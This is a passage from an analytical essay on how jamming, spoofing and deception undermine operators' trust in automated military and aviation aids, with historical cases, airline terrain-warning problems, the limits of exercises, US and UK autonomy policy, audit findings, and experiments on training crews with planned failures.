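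Other weapons were less affected by jamming. Nearly 90% of GBU-39s, which are small satellite-guided bombs, struck their targets, and the British Storm Shadow missile resists jamming because it also compares the ground below with a stored map. A force can therefore protect itself by using aids that fail for different reasons, as long as crews know which ones are still working. Ukrainian officials nevertheless expected the weapons that were effective at the time to lose much of their value within a year. One American analyst told The New York Times that a new weapon has only about two weeks at its peak before countermeasures emerge.

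### Terrain warnings in airliners

Spoofing near a war also affects people who are not its targets. Since about September 2023, airline crews over the Middle East, and later around the Black Sea and elsewhere, have reported that their satellite navigation receivers showed false positions. Armed forces probably transmit the false signals to mislead drones and missiles.

An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground and tells the crew to pull up if a collision seems close. Pilots had learned over decades that this warning is rare and that they should normally obey it at once. A false satellite position can trigger it over a plain or at cruising height. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that an American Airlines crew heard it over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, higher than any mountain on Earth.

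OPSGROUP, an association of pilots, dispatchers and others who work in international flying, published a study of the problem the same month. It estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day at the start of 2024 and about 1,500 by August. Roughly 2,000 crew members answered its survey, and about 70% rated their concern for flight safety as very high or extreme. OPSGROUP warned that repeated false alerts were wearing away crews' trust in the terrain system. A safety bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, revised in July 2024, lists false terrain warnings among the effects of satellite interference.

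These findings show that false warnings occur and that crews worry about them, but they do not measure how often a crew would ignore a true warning, which is the real danger. The respondents chose to answer a survey about spoofing, so they were probably more concerned about it than pilots in general. The closest experimental evidence is the simulator study by Smith and colleagues, in which many pilots switched off a ground-proximity alarm after false warnings.

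At 32,000 feet the crew can safely reject the order to climb, because spoofing does not affect the ordinary altimeter, which measures air pressure. On an approach in cloud near high ground, the crew may have no independent evidence in time. A needless climb there is so much less harmful than a crash that a crew should obey even if only one warning in a thousand is true. Some aircraft systems keep the false data after the aircraft leaves the affected area, so a false warning may come hours later, near the destination. Pilots who have learned to doubt the system over a war zone need to treat it differently at low altitude, and they may not always know whether their aircraft has recovered.

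### Whether the outcomes were visible

How quickly operators noticed a failure depended mostly on what they could see, and how quickly they recovered depended on whether they had an alternative.

| Case | What operators could see | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| German radar and Window | Far too many echoes, at once | New tactics within weeks, a new fighter radar in about half a year |
| British bombers' radar signals | A normal screen | They kept using the equipment for months |
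| Patriot in 2003 | Some impossible tracks, but a plausible label in the Tornado's case | The second shootdown came about ten days after the first |
| Excalibur | Many of the misses, but not their cause | Some units stopped within weeks, others over several months |
| JDAM | Misses, whose cause the assessments identified as jamming | Improved guidance arrived about three months after the first use |
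| Airliners' terrain warnings | Impossible warnings at cruising height, plausible ones near the ground | Crews dismiss warnings they know to be false, and may come to doubt true ones |

The German controllers and the gun crews in Ukraine could see for themselves that something was wrong, and their main difficulty was finding a substitute for the aid. The British bomber crews and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no such warning, because what they saw was consistent with a working aid. Their cases are the better guide for a radar crew under a selective attack, whose wrong labels would also look like ordinary ones.

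However, operators who could see the outcomes did not always use the aid better. Excalibur crews had an ordinary shell to fall back on and could stop using Excalibur without losing much. Airline crews have no second terrain warning system, so the false alarms they see may teach them a habit that is dangerous when an alarm is real.

Attacks on aids are probably harder to detect than the historical record suggests. Window became famous because it worked suddenly and in plain view, and the Excalibur figures exist because observers could count the misses. An enemy pilot's mistake led the British to discover the receivers that homed in on Monica. An attack that caused a few wrong labels on the cases that mattered, and then ended with the war or the loss of the crew, might be recorded only as an unexplained defeat or as operator error.

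## What exercises and tests can show operators

An exercise can give crews feedback on outcomes. Its organisers also know when an attack on the aid began and which cases it affected, information that wartime records rarely contain. But the results describe only the attacks the organisers used, on crews who knew they were in an exercise.

### Which attacks an exercise can include

Planners can include a method of attack in an exercise only if they know about it, can reproduce it and have permission to use it. An enemy's best methods are the least likely to meet these conditions because the enemy hides them, as it does its wartime reserve modes.

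Suppose the planners try five different methods and the aid withstands all of them. If the five were a random sample of the methods open to the enemy, and the planners began with no idea how many the aid would withstand, the chance that it withstands a sixth is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. But an enemy who has ten untried methods and knows which of them work needs only one that does. The chance that the aid withstands all ten is (5 + 1)/(5 + 10 + 1), or 37.5%. For that chance to reach 95%, the aid would have to withstand 189 different methods without a failure. Running the same five methods on thousands more tracks would not raise it.

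Even these figures are optimistic, because the attack methods used in exercises are not a random sample. Planners usually know a method because somebody has already used it or their own side invented it, and engineers have often tuned the aid to resist it.

Safety rules also keep some well-known attack methods out of exercises. Satellite navigation signals are weak, and a jammer that affects a brigade can also affect nearby airliners and ships. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff manual *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada for Testing, Training, and Exercises* sets out how units must coordinate their jamming with civil authorities beforehand. The Federal Aviation Administration warns pilots of planned interference, and the radio call "stop buzzer" ends it in an emergency. Crews therefore tend to meet satellite jamming at remote ranges and at announced times. Spoofing is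 even harder to permit, because a false position could mislead an airliner's crew without their noticing.

Realistic opponents are also expensive. The Pentagon's operational test office wanted some of the F-35 fighter's trials to take place in a simulator because outdoor ranges could not reproduce modern air defences in realistic numbers. The simulator took years to build, and the trials in it finished only in September 2023. A simulator avoids the safety problem and much of the secrecy problem, but its simulated enemy can do only what intelligence analysts know or guess the real one can do.

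Organisers may also need an exercise to end in a particular way. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US war game that cost about $250 million, the retired Marine general who played the enemy sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships so that thousands of troops could practise the rest of the plan, and then limited what he could do. Joint Forces Command, which ran the game, acknowledged in its report that constraints on the opposing force had grown until the outcome was scripted.

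More now depends on exercise results in the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants realistic exercises, and combat when possible, to determine which autonomous systems the department expands quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The leaders of the project preparing the new command repeated this in an October letter, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

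When a military chooses the aid with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate the aid's reliability. If ten aids are each right on 90% of cases and each faces 200 exercise cases, the best of them will score about 93% by luck alone. The crew that receives it will overestimate its reliability even before an enemy interferes. Selection also favours aids that withstand the attacks used in the competition, whether or not they withstand others. Combat is a better test of resistance to enemy attacks, though an enemy may still be saving its best method.

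### What the rules require

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons include systems that identify targets, cue them to an operator or rank them, as long as the operator controls which targets to engage. The radar operator's aid would fall under the directive if it were part of an air-defence weapon, but probably not if it were used only for surveillance, since the directive excludes systems that are not weapons.

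Under the directive, testing and training together must give "sufficient confidence" that a system works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures." An opponent who follows a fixed script would not be adaptive. The directive's definition of failure includes perceived as well as actual loss of function, and it lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes. By this definition, an enemy who tricks a crew into switching off a working aid has caused a failure.

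The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. The services must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including those an adversary might create. The display must give "transparent feedback on system status", which is difficult when the system degrades without any visible sign.

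Under the directive, a weapon that needed approval from senior officials needs it again if "expected adversarial countermeasures" change substantially, but nobody can expect a method they have not thought of. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, and neither do certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. For an aid like the radar operator's, the services have to notice through their own monitoring that the threat has changed. The directive sets no minimum for reliability under attack or for the number of attacks to test, and leaves officials to develop such thresholds. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition.

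The deputy secretary can waive the senior approval in cases of urgent need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Urgent need is most likely in a war, when enemy methods are also changing fastest.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed it, and no revised text seems to have become public by early December.

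According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the revised targeting doctrine that US forces approved in April 2026 foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor it. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision drew on exercises and wargames, among other sources. Operators who mainly monitor an aid have fewer disagreements with it to learn from.

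The British counterpart to the US directive is the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which sets out five principles for military AI. It requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and the ministry to keep reviewing and testing their performance, particularly in new contexts. It also requires the relevant people to understand the systems and their outputs. The policy covers more kinds of system than the US directive but gives less detail about adversaries, and neither specifies how many attacks are enough.

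### What testers and auditors have found

The most useful findings on crews come from tests of weapon systems in general rather than of AI. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017 in which friendly teams attacked the software of weapons under development. The teams routinely found weaknesses that could stop a weapon from doing its job. Programme officials had believed their systems were secure and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

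Two of the tests show how ordinary unreliability can hide an attack. In one, the attacking team rebooted a system, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for it. In the other, an intrusion alarm correctly detected the team, but operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. In both cases, the operators' accurate knowledge of their equipment kept them from noticing the attack. The GAO judged the tests limited in scope and sophistication, so the systems probably had more weaknesses than the teams found.

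The evidence on AI-enabled systems is more about procedures than performance. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of 10 officials, each working on a different one of more than 300 military AI projects. Some of the tools identify targets and others support tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although Pentagon guidelines encourage continuous monitoring. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten positions.

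Three officials in ten is a small number to generalise from. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But monitoring matters more for aids that an enemy may attack than for most other equipment, because it is the main way to detect an attack that no exercise included. The survey provides little evidence about whether these aids would keep working under jamming or spoofing, and detailed results of that kind are usually secret.

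The capacity for independent testing has also shrunk. The operational test office reviews whether weapons have passed realistic tests that include adversary action. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

### Training with planned failures

An exercise that cannot include the enemy's actual method might still teach crews to check an aid's output. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this idea with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. An aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, one group saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses, while the other was only told that it might be wrong. The researchers then recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis participants looked at, and eventually had the aid give false advice.

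The group that had experienced failures checked significantly more than the group that had only heard about them, but it still did not check everything it should have. The researchers concluded that such training reduces complacency without removing it. Participants who followed the false advice had checked less than others. Each group had about a dozen people, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the training increased checking than that it prevented errors.

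Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell later tested whether this kind of training helps with a different kind of failure. In *Experience of automation failures in training* (2016), they trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated plant. For one group the automation was perfect, for another it detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and for the third it failed to detect them. A week later, all three groups worked for three hours with automation that made both kinds of error.

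In a simulated plant, people who had trained with automation that missed faults were very likely to follow it when it misdiagnosed one. Their practice had taught them that it could overlook a fault, but not that it could be wrong about a fault it had found. Exercises that rely on known attacks may have the same weakness, since a crew that has practised against jamming may be no better prepared for spoofing. However, the simulation did not include an enemy, and the training might have worked better if an instructor had explained the connection between the two kinds of failure.

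The evidence is mixed on whether practice with a failing aid leaves operators too distrustful. The students in the ship-classification experiments still rated their aid lower after it had recovered from a bad spell. But in the experiment by Sauer and colleagues, the differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during a test session a week later. That suggests a few hours of practice with a failing aid do little lasting damage to trust, at least if people keep using the aid. It also suggests that any caution the training created may wear off, in which case crews would need to repeat the training.

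The number of attacks in an exercise programme also matters. An operator who counts every track equally, whether attacked or normal, will abandon a mostly sound aid if attacks cut its reliability to 50% on more than a third of the exercise tracks. Telling crews afterwards which tracks were attacked would let them keep separate records of the aid's reliability under attack and in normal conditions.

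Distrust and better checking can look alike in a training report because both reduce how often operators accept the aid's labels. An operator who has learned to distrust the aid rejects more labels, both right and wrong, while one who has learned to check rejects mainly the wrong ones. An instructor has to count the wrong labels each operator accepts to tell apart the two radar operators compared earlier, who accepted 84% and 60% of wrong labels.

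| Wrong labels in the exercise | Tracks needed if the aid stays 95% reliable | Chance of mistaking one kind of operator for the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | About one in five |
| 50 | 1,000 | About one in 30 |

(The last column assumes that the instructor uses a single cut-off, such as eight or more of the ten wrong labels accepted, to identify the less watchful operator.)

Planting 50 wrong labels among 200 tracks would save time, but the aid would then be only 75% reliable, and crews would learn habits that suit a poor aid. Exercises with rare failures are more realistic but take about five times as long.

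### Knowing how an aid works

Much of the laboratory evidence suggests that trust in an aid comes mainly from its record. Evidence from British railways suggests that understanding the aid matters at least as much once its record is good. An automated system there sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. Signallers can override it on part of the track without turning it off, and often do. It does not show which route it will set next, so they rely on their knowledge of how it behaves.

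Researchers watched experienced signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes each and compared their behaviour with their answers to a trust questionnaire. Signallers in very similar conditions behaved quite differently. Groups that differed in how often they intervened, or in how long they spent not involved in signalling, also differed on some parts of trust. How well signallers felt they understood the automation was the strongest factor in their trust, ahead of its reliability and competence.

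These signallers all used the same highly reliable system, so its actual reliability could explain little of the difference between them. The study therefore does not show that understanding would matter more than reliability once an aid's reliability had collapsed. It was also observational, and intervening often may improve people's understanding as much as understanding changes how they intervene.

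Understanding how an aid works could help a crew respond to an attack it has not seen before. A crew that knows its aid identifies aircraft by their radar signals can work out that a false signal would cause a wrong identification, and that an aircraft's speed and height are separate evidence of what it is. The airline pilots who kept using the sideways part of a false landing signal reasoned in a similar way.

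However, explaining an aid's errors can raise trust too far. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. After seeing the aid make errors, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless they had learned why it might err. Those who knew the reason trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Training that explains an aid's ordinary faults may therefore prevent undue distrust but also make crews too ready to excuse errors that an enemy has caused.

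### Whether exercises can calibrate trust

Hostile exercises can teach crews that an aid's reliability can change, even if the enemy later uses a different method of attack. In the earlier example, three right and three wrong labels were 146 times as likely from a 50% aid as from a 95% one. After seeing those labels, a crew that had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to only 13%, while a crew that had started at 1 in 20 would raise it to 88%. Exercises can therefore make a crew much quicker to recognise a new attack, provided it produces visible errors. They can also maintain the skills crews need when they switch the aid off, which German controllers had to improvise after Hamburg.

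A crew that is readier to suspect an attack may also suspect one when there is none. Even a sound aid occasionally gives two wrong labels in a row, which would lead the readier crew to put the chance of an attack at 84%, against 9% for the other crew. The readier crew loses little if it then checks the radar picture or asks another unit, but it may lose more than it gains if it switches the aid off for the night.

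The opposing argument is that an exercise cannot calibrate trust for war, because the aid's wartime reliability depends on an attack method that nobody on its own side has seen. The enemy may also watch the exercises, or read about them, and avoid the methods the crews have practised against. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging vulnerability from low-stakes periods, and their warning applies here because even a demanding exercise has lower stakes for the enemy than a war.

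I think this argument is right about the number, but exercises can still put an upper limit on the aid's reliability under attack. If the aid is right on only 60% of cases when a friendly team attacks it, an enemy able to use the same method can reduce it to 60% or lower. If it is right on 95%, the enemy may still have a better method. A commander can sensibly give crews the 60% figure as a warning, but should not present the 95% figure as the aid's reliability in war.

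Experiments could settle whether practice against known attacks helps crews with unknown ones. Researchers would train crews on several attack methods, hold one back, and compare their response to it with that of crews who had trained without attacks. They would also have to include long periods with a reliable aid, to see whether the trained crews used it less. Sauer and colleagues came closest to such a test. In their study, practice with an aid that missed faults did not carry over to an aid that gave wrong diagnoses.
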